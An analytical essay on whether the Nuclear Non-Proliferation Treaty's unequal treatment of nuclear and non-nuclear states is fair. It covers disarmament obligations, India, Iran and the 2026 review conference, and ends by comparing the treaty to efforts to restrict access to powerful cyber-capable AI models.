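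Some theorists believe that more nuclear states would mean fewer wars, because nobody would dare to attack a state with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Joseph Nye, writing in the Taipei Times (2005), calls this the "porcupine theory" and objects that it assumes perfect rationality. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, cites five cases in which states without nuclear weapons attacked states that had them, including Argentina's invasion of the British-held Falklands in 1982. He accepts that nuclear weapons may be a strong deterrent between stable rivals, but points out that social scientists don't know how strong. This uncertainty supports the treaty, since nobody could reverse a nuclear war that resulted from too much confidence in deterrence.

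On the second premise, Nye allows that a state might be free to take a nuclear risk that only its own people bore. But one state's bomb can lead its neighbours to build theirs, as happened with China, India and Pakistan, and a nuclear explosion may harm people far beyond the countries at war. *Fighting Proliferation* raises the related risk of catalytic war, in which a smaller state's use of the bomb draws in larger powers. Preventing such a war benefits states with and without nuclear weapons, which on this view justifies even discriminatory inspections.

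The third premise is the most disputed. Bass says that those who demand equality think it would be best if nobody had the bomb, second best if everybody did, and worst if only their rivals did. Defenders of the treaty reverse the last two. Which order is right for a state depends partly on where it is. Ireland, which began the UN campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, had no nuclear-armed enemy next door, so it lost little by going without a bomb, and it gained from other states' restraint. A state that borders a hostile nuclear power gives up much more. The premise is therefore plausible for most states but doubtful for a threatened state that nobody protects.

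The fourth premise had early support. In the 1950s a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, advised the US government on arms control. Weiss reports that the panel concluded states had produced too much bomb material for anyone to verify that a disarming state had declared it all. Nye adds that authoritarian states would probably be the most successful cheats. Even honest disarmament could be unstable, because states would remember how to rebuild their weapons and might race to do so in a crisis. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) still considered abolition a possible long-term goal but unlikely soon among the nine states that now have the bomb.

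But the nuclear states partly control whether this premise stays true. If they refuse to develop better inspections or reduce their arsenals, abolition remains unachievable, and they can cite that as a reason to keep their weapons.

### Nye's conditions

Nye, a former US assistant secretary of defence, had defended the treaty's inequality since the 1980s. In his 2005 column he asks what states would accept if they judged impartially and cared about consequences. He imagines them debating in 1939 whether the United States should invent the bomb. They might say that either all states or none should have it, but they might approve if they knew that Nazi Germany would otherwise get it first.

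Nye argues that such states could accept unequal possession if the owners kept the weapons only for self-defence, took special steps to make their use less likely, and reduced their arsenals as political conditions allowed. The weapons would also have to help preserve the independence of all states rather than serve conquest.

Nye thought that the NPT came close to meeting these conditions, but the treaty's text supports this only in part. Article VI requires states to negotiate disarmament, and the preamble cites the UN Charter's ban on attacks on other states' independence. No article limits nuclear weapons to self-defence or requires precautions against accidental launch, so whether the nuclear-weapon states meet those two conditions depends on their own policies.

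Russia's treatment of Ukraine breaks the condition about independence. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for economic and security assistance. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, despite its promises to respect Ukraine's borders, and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Bass, writing before that invasion, thought the annexation had damaged the whole effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because it suggested that a state that disarms may regret it.

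A nuclear-armed state that breaks Nye's conditions can no longer use his argument to explain why others should accept its weapons. But this does not automatically give non-nuclear states a good reason to build a bomb, since another arsenal would still endanger everyone else.

### The forecast of 1963

In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study of how far nuclear weapons might spread. It listed eight states that might acquire them by 1973 and forecast that many more would follow as costs fell. A month later Kennedy warned publicly that 15 to 25 states might have the weapons in the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recounts this in the magazine Asterisk and contrasts these forecasts with today's nine nuclear-armed states.

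That contrast is easy to misread. The eight would have joined four existing nuclear states, for a total of twelve by 1973, when the actual total was six. Over a longer period, however, half of the states in the study did build a bomb.

| State in the 1963 study | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Secretly built a bomb in 1967 |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 |
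| South Africa | Built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989 |
| Australia, Germany, Japan, Sweden | Never built a bomb |

Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on McNamara's list, built nuclear weapons later. The list was therefore a reasonable guide to which countries were likely to try, although it was wrong about how soon. Kennedy's figure of up to 25 nuclear states was much less accurate.

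The treaty was only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Robichaud compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992, and several states with active weapons programmes also stayed out for many years. Iraq, Romania and North Korea broke the rules while they were members. Much of the stronger enforcement came only after India's nuclear test in 1974, when exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under IAEA inspection. Later, Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

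Alliances also helped dissuade some states from building a bomb. Of the four states in the table that never built one, Australia, Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States expected its allies to give up nuclear ambitions in return. Sweden had no such alliance, so protection can't be the whole explanation. Cost deterred some governments, but not the most determined. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, declared in 1965 that if India got the bomb his country would too, even if its people had to eat grass.

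The treaty itself mainly reassured governments. A government that would rather not pay for a bomb can safely go without one only if it believes its neighbours are doing the same, and inspections give it some evidence that they are. Robichaud thinks the resulting norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, export controls or pressure. Nobody can measure the norm's separate effect, because it developed together with the alliances and the treaty.

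If alliances were a major reason that states did not build nuclear weapons, this both helps and hurts the case for unequal possession. American protection was worth having because the United States had the bomb, so its allies' restraint depended on the inequality. But those allies also gave up less than they seemed to, since another state's weapons defended them. States with dangerous neighbours and no protector gave up the most.

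Foreign Policy In Focus quotes Jonathan Schell, a leading advocate of nuclear abolition, as calling it "absolutely unworkable" to keep nuclear weapons while stopping others from getting them. Only three more states have built nuclear weapons since 1974, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up. That is a better record than Schell's argument suggests, though the restraint may not last.

### India's objection

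India had no protector against China, which defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. In May 1998 India carried out five nuclear tests. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), whose title refers to South Africa's system of racial segregation. He argued that the NPT divided states arbitrarily and that India's security mattered as much as any other state's.

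The cut-off date is the clearest example. Weiss believes that India probably decided against the treaty once it became clear that the date would include China and exclude India. In 1960 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, told Prime Minister Nehru that he could build a bomb in about a year, and Nehru told him to wait for his order. If Bhabha's estimate was right, India might have qualified had it gone ahead, and the date penalised it for holding back while rewarding states that had tested early. During the negotiations India's delegate compared the nuclear powers to a drunkard emperor who banned drinking.

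The date does have a practical purpose. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no state could rush to test a bomb in time. A future date would have encouraged every state with a weapons programme to do so. An earlier date, such as 1963, would have excluded China without making it disarm. Singh is right that the cut-off reflects no difference in need or conduct. Defenders of the treaty can concede this, because none of their four premises is that the five states deserved their weapons.

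Singh's second argument is harder to answer. Western governments keep nuclear weapons because they believe deterrence prevents war. If deterrence works for them, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

One reply is that South Asia is more dangerous, but this reasoning would also have disqualified two of the five, the Soviet Union and China. India and Pakistan are neighbours with a long-running territorial dispute, and each would have very little warning of a missile strike. Pakistan carried out its own tests within three weeks of India's, which Singh himself called predictable. The next year the two countries fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and Bass cites the economist Amartya Sen and the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argue that the new weapons had emboldened Pakistan. In 1969, though, there were a million Soviet troops on the border with China, and Mao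 set off hydrogen bombs in China's western deserts.

A more consistent reply is that an Indian bomb could increase the danger to everyone else even if India is as responsible as the five and deterrence protects it exactly as it protects France. With the invented odds above, a sixth nuclear state raises the chance of an unintended launch over 50 years from 22% to 26%, whichever state it is. This is a good reason for India not to build the bomb, but an equally good reason for France to give up its own.

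Singh also complained that American and allied security guarantees covered Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia but left out Africa and southern Asia. India had sought a guarantee in the 1960s and failed to get one, although its policy of joining neither Cold War bloc probably made one harder to arrange. If the world gains from a threatened state's restraint, it seems fair that the world should help to defend that state, but the treaty contains no such promise.

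Singh presented 1995 as the turning point, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely after an initial term of 25 years. He thought this made the inequality permanent and left India no choice. His account is only partly convincing as an explanation, because India had already tested a device in 1974, and Weiss traces its interest in keeping the option of a bomb back to the 1950s. It is stronger as a complaint about fairness, since people may reasonably accept an inequality for 25 years that they would refuse to accept permanently.

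### Is unfairness a pretext?

Christopher Ford, a former US official who worked on nuclear non-proliferation, thinks fairness is the wrong standard. In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Ford (2011) observes that the Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an early incendiary weapon, and that its rivals wanted the weapon but do not seem to have complained of injustice. He suspects that governments that want nuclear weapons now talk about fairness because the moral case against proliferation is so strong that they need a moral answer to it.

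Critics sometimes make Ford's position sound more extreme than it is. Tannenwald and Foreign Policy In Focus both quote his phrase about "a cynical rationalization" for seeking dangerous weapons, but in the same sentence he allows that the complaint may come from "genuine resentment".

He has some evidence. According to Weiss, Bhabha told a colleague that India should first prove itself and only then talk about Gandhi and a world without nuclear weapons, so some of India's moral language was probably tactical.

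But a bad motive does not refute a complaint. A speeding driver who says that the police stop only people of one race may just want to avoid a fine, and may still be right. The motive also can't explain every complaint. Tannenwald notes that states with no active weapons programme regularly make the same objection, and quotes diplomats from Egypt and Brazil. France objected too, although it was one of the five. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a French diplomatic note from de Gaulle's presidency which said that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the non-nuclear nations. France already had the bomb and did not need an excuse to get one, though it may have had its own reasons to dislike a treaty that the superpowers had shaped.

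Ford's other argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation, so an unfair arrangement that prevents this is "a perfectly good solution". If more states had the bomb, possession would be more equal but everyone would be less safe. The demand for equality can lead to this kind of spread. In 1965 China, which had already tested its own bomb, proposed to help Indonesia get nuclear weapons, and Indonesia's foreign minister wanted more African and Asian countries to have them too.

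This defeats the demand for more nuclear states, but the arrangement could be made fairer in other ways. The five nuclear-weapon states could accept the same inspections of their civilian reactors as everyone else, or reduce their arsenals, without any new state getting the bomb. Ford replies that the case for disarmament is about danger and that fairness adds little to it, but a government can consistently care about both danger and fairness.

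He also accuses some critics of contradicting themselves when they call nuclear weapons useless and then complain of being denied them. That is a fair point against anyone who wants the weapons, but it doesn't apply to those who object to living under the threat of other states' weapons.

Unfairness can also add to the danger. Tannenwald reports that at one of the treaty's review conferences, the nuclear powers failed to persuade non-aligned states to accept stricter inspections, which would have fallen mostly on states without the bomb. She thinks such states often refuse because the new duties seem unfair, not because they doubt that inspections work, though she concedes that security and economic interests may also make them reluctant. If she is right, even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe has a reason to make the treaty fairer.

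### Useful to the world, but not a right of the five

Even if the world is safer with a few nuclear-armed states than with many, it doesn't follow that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have a right to be the few. Similarly, a fishing village running out of fish may sensibly ban new boats because it can't yet get the owners of its five existing boats to stop. The ban helps the whole village, but it doesn't mean those five owners deserve the fish.

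The treaty's wording is compatible with this view. It defines nuclear-weapon states and gives them duties, but it contains no statement that they have a right to the weapons, and the 1995 extension did not add one. Singh was describing a political effect when he said the extension had legitimised their arsenals.

It's difficult to find a principle that would give exactly these five states a right to nuclear weapons. Being first shows only that a state was quick or rich. The five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which has special responsibility for peace. But in 1968 the government in Taiwan held China's seat, while the government in Beijing had the bomb. Requiring democracy would have excluded the Soviet Union and China and admitted India. Bass adds that democracy offers less protection here than in other matters, because a nuclear crisis may leave a leader only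 minutes to decide, too little time to consult a parliament.

Bass takes most seriously the claim of a state in extreme danger. He thinks the least objectionable case would be a democracy that faced an enemy as terrible as Nazi Germany, had tried every other defence and worked to get rid of its nuclear weapons once the danger had passed. He concludes that probably no major arsenal today meets this standard. The Soviet Union, against which the United States, Britain and France built up their forces, dissolved in 1991.

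The same standard counts against new nuclear states, so it helps Singh's argument less than he might hope. If nobody has a right to the weapons, India can't claim that China's arsenal gives it a right to its own. Bass compares the bomb to morphine, which only licensed doctors may prescribe. Few people call that rule unfair to everyone else, because it protects the public.

The NPT lacks two features of medical licensing. Anyone may train as a doctor, and a doctor who misuses morphine can lose the licence, but no state can qualify as a nuclear-weapon state after 1966, and none of the five can lose that status through misconduct. The treaty instead promised the other states access to peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) and negotiations on disarmament (Article VI) in return for their restraint.

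## What non-nuclear states were promised and what they received

The nuclear powers' first drafts of the treaty dealt only with the spread of weapons and contained neither promise. Negotiators added them as Articles IV and VI after non-nuclear states joined the talks, according to a book review from the Arms Control Association. The two articles are supposed to make the inequality fair, so it matters exactly what they require of the nuclear powers and how far those states have complied.

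### Access to nuclear technology

Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", as long as it respects the ban on weapons. Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help must do so, especially in developing countries. But the article specifies no sum of money or particular technology, so a government that refuses to sell a certain kind of plant does not clearly break it.

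Most disputes concern enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for a reactor or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. In a debate that the Carnegie Endowment (2011) summarised, Ford suggested that Article IV might guarantee the benefits of nuclear technology, but not access to particular technologies that inspectors can't adequately check. On this reading, a country that buys its fuel abroad and gets electricity from its reactors has received what it was promised.

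The United Arab Emirates accepted roughly that deal when it permanently gave up enrichment in an agreement with the United States. South Korea sought American consent to enrich uranium but failed to win it in 2013, although Washington accepted enrichment in Japan and Europe. Tannenwald names only six non-nuclear members that were enriching uranium at the time: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. To the others, she writes, the pressure not to start looks like the "haves" pulling up a drawbridge behind them. Each new plant shortens the time that some government would need to build a bomb, which is a good reason to limit enrichment. But the same reason applies to existing plants, and it would support putting all of them under international control.

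It is also unclear how much of the help members received was due to the treaty. The IAEA has promoted peaceful nuclear technology since 1957, eleven years before the treaty opened for signature. Until 1992, the main exporting countries did not require buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. Individual suppliers could therefore keep helping India and Pakistan, which had never signed the treaty (Stewart and Sultan, *India, Pakistan and the NSG*, 2019). For two decades, states could get some of the same help as members without giving up the option of building a bomb.

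Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost. They never received those benefits, but the idea of using nuclear explosives to dig canals soon lost its appeal.

### What Article VI requires

Under Article VI, each member undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty that would also abolish other major weapons. The article sets no date for nuclear disarmament and creates no body to judge progress. It applies to all members, including those without nuclear weapons.

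This wording was a compromise. According to Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), India and Egypt wanted the treaty to require cuts in existing arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union refused, warning that tying disarmament to non-proliferation could mean achieving neither. Mexico then proposed the phrase about good faith, followed by a list of specific goals. The superpowers kept the phrase but not the list. The United States suggested replacing compulsory cuts with a later review, at which members could protest if stockpiles kept growing. Some of the states that pressed hardest for disarmament had nuclear ambitions of their own, according to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*, so the superpowers had some reason to doubt their motives.

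Ford concludes that Article VI requires an honest attempt to negotiate and no particular step beyond that. The International Court of Justice (1996) interpreted it more strictly, as "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them if its survival were at stake, but all fourteen agreed that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

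Ford objects that the opinion is only advisory and that nobody had asked the court about Article VI. He adds that the drafters stated firm duties plainly elsewhere in the treaty, and could easily have written that states must conclude negotiations if they had meant it. His textual point is good, and no state can conclude a treaty alone. His procedural objections are weaker, since the court may still be right about a question it wasn't asked. The Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* quotes a joint statement from January 2022 in which the five nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their duty under Article VI. The statement uses the treaty's own words, which fit either reading.

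Even on the narrow reading, the nuclear states must negotiate in good faith. Similarly, an owner who promises to negotiate the sale of a house in good faith doesn't have to sell it, but breaks the promise by refusing to discuss a price while building an extension for their grandchildren to live in.

### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026. This 83% cut is an achievement, though most of it came in the 1990s. If cuts continued at the average pace of those four decades, about 1,450 warheads a year, the last one would be gone around 2034.

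The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, partly because they revised their estimate for Russia. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on high alert. The five nuclear-weapon states own about 95% of the usable warheads, and none is preparing to give them up.

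| State | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Recent steps |
|---|---:|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Replacing Soviet-era missiles and submarines |
| United States | 3,700 | Developing a new land-based missile, submarine and bomber |
| China | 620 | Added about 20 warheads in 2025 and is filling new missile silos |
| France | 290 | President ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Raised its upper limit from 225 to 260 in 2021 |

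Modernisation alone doesn't break Article VI, since a state that keeps weapons for the time being should keep them safe and reliable. But it shows how long a government expects to have them. Because the new American missile is years late, the United States now plans to keep the current one in service until at least 2050, eighty years after the treaty came into force. France and Britain have stopped publishing figures about their arsenals, which makes any future cuts harder to verify.

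The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes that this left the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that in June no nuclear-armed states were negotiating any. Russia had offered to respect the old limits for another year. The United States had proposed talks among all five nuclear-weapon states, which China rejected as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others. China has a point, since its arsenal is about a sixth the size of the American one, but its arsenal is also growing faster than any other country's.

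Scheinman (2021) notes that some members attribute such disputes to bad faith and others to poor relations between the major powers. Ford's reading allows for the second view, because a state may honestly try to negotiate and fail. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the legal scholar Daniel Joyner, Ford's opponent in the 2011 debate, replied that even successful arms control talks are not disarmament talks. Agreeing to cap warheads at several thousand is indeed different from agreeing to get rid of them. The cuts of the 1990s fit Ford's version of Article VI fairly well, but the position in 2026 hardly fits it at all, because no talks are being held and an offer to hold them is very weak evidence of good faith.

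### How fairness entered the negotiations

In 1995, members met to decide whether to extend the treaty, which gave non-nuclear states an unusual chance to demand something in return. Tannenwald draws on a study of that conference by the political scientist Cecilia Albin, who sees arms control as "mutual obligations and mutual rights". Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Kuwait and Lebanon refused to accept a permanent extension unless Israel joined and took on the same duties as its neighbours.

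The Arab states, which had complained about fairness, settled for a resolution that called on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty. Albin argues that they would otherwise have insisted on a vote on extending the treaty. The conference still failed to agree on a declaration about how well members had kept the treaty, and she identifies the dispute over disarmament under Article VI as the most important reason.

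The promised concession was hard to obtain. In 2010 treaty members agreed to hold a conference two years later on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The conference did not take place as planned, and in 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a treaty meeting in protest. An Egyptian ambassador, Hisham Badr, said the region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". By then Egypt had little left to bargain with, because it had agreed to make the treaty permanent. If the treaty had expired every 25 years instead, Egypt would have had another chance to withhold its consent.

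Tannenwald thinks states can accept an unequal treaty as long as the inequality is temporary, even if its end is distant. In her view, many non-nuclear states have come to believe the treaty now preserves the nuclear powers' position. They also notice that the IAEA and the Security Council police the spread of weapons, but no institution polices disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one.

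### Does disarmament slow the spread of weapons?

The evidence that broken promises on disarmament drove other states to build the bomb is weak. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, argues that security, economic and political factors explain what states do about proliferation, and that the American arsenal adds little or nothing to the explanation. The timing also gives little support to a simple link, since India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, at the end of the decade with the deepest arsenal cuts.

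Disarmament could lead some American allies to build nuclear weapons if it weakened the American protection that has helped dissuade them from doing so. An Arms Control Association article cites a count of 31 countries under that protection.

In response to the sceptics, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the treaty in the 1990s, during or soon after major American and Soviet arms agreements. It doubts that Argentina and Brazil would have joined if both superpowers had insisted on keeping their weapons permanently. Political changes at home also mattered in these countries, so their decisions show at most that disarmament helped.

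Jeffrey Knopf's Belfer Center policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, supports the weaker link that Tannenwald saw in the dispute over stricter inspections: governments that feel cheated may withhold their help in enforcing the rules. Knopf expects the effect to be modest, and Ford doubts even that. In *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*, published by New Paradigms Forum, Ford argues that American steps towards disarmament improved the atmosphere at meetings but not other states' positions. Knopf replies to this kind of evidence that non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about signs that the nuclear powers intend to give up their weapons eventually, such as ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty.

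Whoever is right about this, the nuclear powers still owe the non-nuclear states what they promised, even if those states can manage without it.

### India's exception

The promise of nuclear trade is worth less to treaty members if a state can get the same trade without giving up nuclear weapons. After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries tightened their rules and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In 2008 the group exempted India from its 1992 rule that buyers must accept inspections at all their nuclear sites.

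The United States had pushed for this since 2005, when President George W. Bush agreed to nuclear trade if India separated its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and opened the civilian sites to inspectors. India kept its weapons and could build more. By 2019 it had negotiated nuclear agreements with more than a dozen countries. South Korea, by contrast, had given up the bomb and still could not enrich uranium.

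Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the exception because it brought more of India's reactors under inspection. Indian leaders, who had long shared Singh's view that the treaty was unjust, felt that the exception corrected an old wrong. But the inspections have gaps. Stewart and Sultan describe civilian plants that India leaves outside the system and may place under inspection only while they use foreign fuel. Some analysts fear that this could help India's weapons programme.

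Pakistan asked for the same exception and did not get one. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which was a serious argument for treating Pakistan differently. Stewart and Sultan still conclude that, judged objectively, the two countries are similarly placed as candidates for membership of the group. Pakistan wants the same criteria applied to every state outside the NPT. That would be fairer even if Pakistan were still refused, because it could then see which conditions it had failed to meet.

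Pakistan cited the special treatment as a reason to block talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs. It may have wanted to keep producing it anyway, but the exception gave it an argument that other governments found hard to dismiss.

### Iran and the attacks on inspected sites

Iran joined the treaty and accepted duties that India and Israel never did. Those duties allow it to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes but require it to account for its nuclear material, and the IAEA's board has found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Tannenwald describes a common complaint that other countries punish Iran for attempting more or less what India and Israel have done. Iran's critics can reply that it broke a promise and the other two did not. That difference matters morally, but it also means that a state that wants a bomb is better off outside the treaty.

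The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in June 2025 and again on 28 February 2026, and struck nuclear sites that were subject to IAEA inspections. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that Iran and some other states objected that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

American officials argue that Iran had refused inspectors access and enriched uranium to levels with no civilian use. If a bomb was close, waiting for another round of diplomacy carried a grave risk. Iran denies that it was close. The attackers acted without a decision of the Security Council, the body meant to enforce the rules. A government deciding how much to reveal to inspectors now has less reason to think that openness will protect it. The reactor that Israel bombed in Iraq in 1981 had also been under inspection.

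### The ban treaty

Some states lost patience with Article VI and wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces it partly to the 1996 opinion, in which the court found no complete ban on nuclear weapons in existing law. The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to negotiate one. States adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, and it came into force on 22 January 2021.

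The new treaty has no privileged class, because every member accepts the same ban. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), it had 73 members by the end of 2024, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. None of these states has nuclear weapons, and the treaty binds only its members, so it has not eliminated any warheads.

The nuclear powers can argue that they had no duty to take part in the talks, since Article VI concerns "effective measures" and a ban is not effective unless inspectors can check that a nuclear power has disarmed. That is a reasonable objection to this treaty, but a state that rejects one route to disarmament should propose another if it means to negotiate in good faith.

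### The review conference of 2026

The treaty's eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. It ended without an agreed outcome, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for the long-delayed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces occupied.

This time the immediate cause was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The sentence mostly repeated Article II, which already forbids nuclear weapons to every non-nuclear member. But it singled out one country by name, and the word "never" went further than the treaty, which lets a member withdraw on three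 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that members would not agree and did not put the draft forward.

By then, the non-nuclear states had lost most of the separate dispute over disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, though quarrelling about much else, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the editing removed or weakened, including the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. In Tannenwald's account, non-nuclear states can accept the inequality only if that last principle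 holds.

The final draft asked the nuclear powers only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks. Other members kept a passage supporting the ban on nuclear tests, over American objections. If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the conference might well have adopted this text, and governments could have called it a success although it asked little of the nuclear powers. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the 1985 conference reached agreement when arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. Agreement on a document is therefore a poor measure of whether the nuclear powers are keeping their promise.

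The failure also deprived non-nuclear states of a modest gain. Under the draft, members would have met face to face at the next review conference, due in 2031, to discuss the nuclear powers' reports on their own arsenals. The United States proposed adopting the part of the text on improving the reviews separately, but Russia and China objected. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, reminded governments that their legal duties remained in force, and told the nuclear powers that it was wrong to expect others to keep their side of the treaty without progress on disarmament.

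## How far the nuclear case applies to cyber-capable AI

Writers on AI use the history of the NPT for two purposes. Some use it as a forecast, reasoning that if a treaty helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, a similar restriction might keep dangerous AI models in few hands. Others use it as a moral model, to work out when a few may fairly hold something that everyone else must do without. The comparison can be poor for one purpose and useful for the other. For example, if a restriction on an AI model can last only six months, the NPT is a poor forecast, but insiders may still owe outsiders something for those six months.

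In 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's chief Demis Hassabis, called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that the NPT has a poor record because four more countries have acquired the bomb since its ratification, but one of them, Israel, had already built its bomb by then. The article has a better objection, which is that American protection did more than the treaty. The cyber equivalent of that protection would be a promise to help defend other countries' networks. In June the US government did nearly the opposite when it cut off foreign defenders' access to Mythos.

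### Can a restriction hold?

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can make and inspectors can weigh. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck that made non-proliferation at least partly enforceable, though enforcement took enormous amounts of diplomacy and money, and even military confrontation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability.

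Chips mainly limit who can train a new model. A finished model is a set of files, so how easily a government can restrict it depends on who has them. Glasswing's partners don't have Mythos's files, so Anthropic can cut off their access within hours, which a state can't do after giving away a bomb. A closed model is therefore easier to restrict than a nuclear weapon, as long as nobody steals its files, while an open-weight model is much harder to restrict. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) contrasts Mythos with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released 17 days after Glasswing began. The White House could press Anthropic about its list of customers, but it couldn't recall V4-Pro from anyone who had downloaded it.

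Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still guard them closely, whereas companies build most AI models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. A treaty binds states, so each state would also have to control companies that make money by finding more users. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, adds that the US government also has reason to hesitate, because strict rules might deprive it of the military advantages of leading in AI. Still, only a few companies have built models as capable as Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew two of them in response to a single letter. A government can restrict its own companies quickly but has much less influence over those in other countries.

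Peaceful use is easier to separate from military use with nuclear technology than with AI. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has sought deals of this kind with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero argue that peaceful AI can't be separated from harmful AI in this way, since a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

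In cybersecurity, developers have found a partial way to share a model's benefits without handing over control of it. Anthropic's code-scanning service gives customers patches but not the model itself, much as a country can receive reactor fuel without the machines that made it. This works only while customers have to go through the service, so it fails if the model's files are leaked or stolen.

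Inspection has the same weakness. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and release the most advanced models. This is plausible for a company that lets auditors in, because large data centres are hard to hide and can record what they run. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests access logs as the AI counterpart of the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material. But those accounts work because diverted material is missing from its place. When someone copies a model, the original stays where it was, and a log can record the copying only if the thief used a system that keeps one.

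Nuclear inspectors don't catch everything either. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. But a copied AI model is easier to hide than a bomb programme, because it needs only a suitable computer rather than buildings, equipment and years of work.

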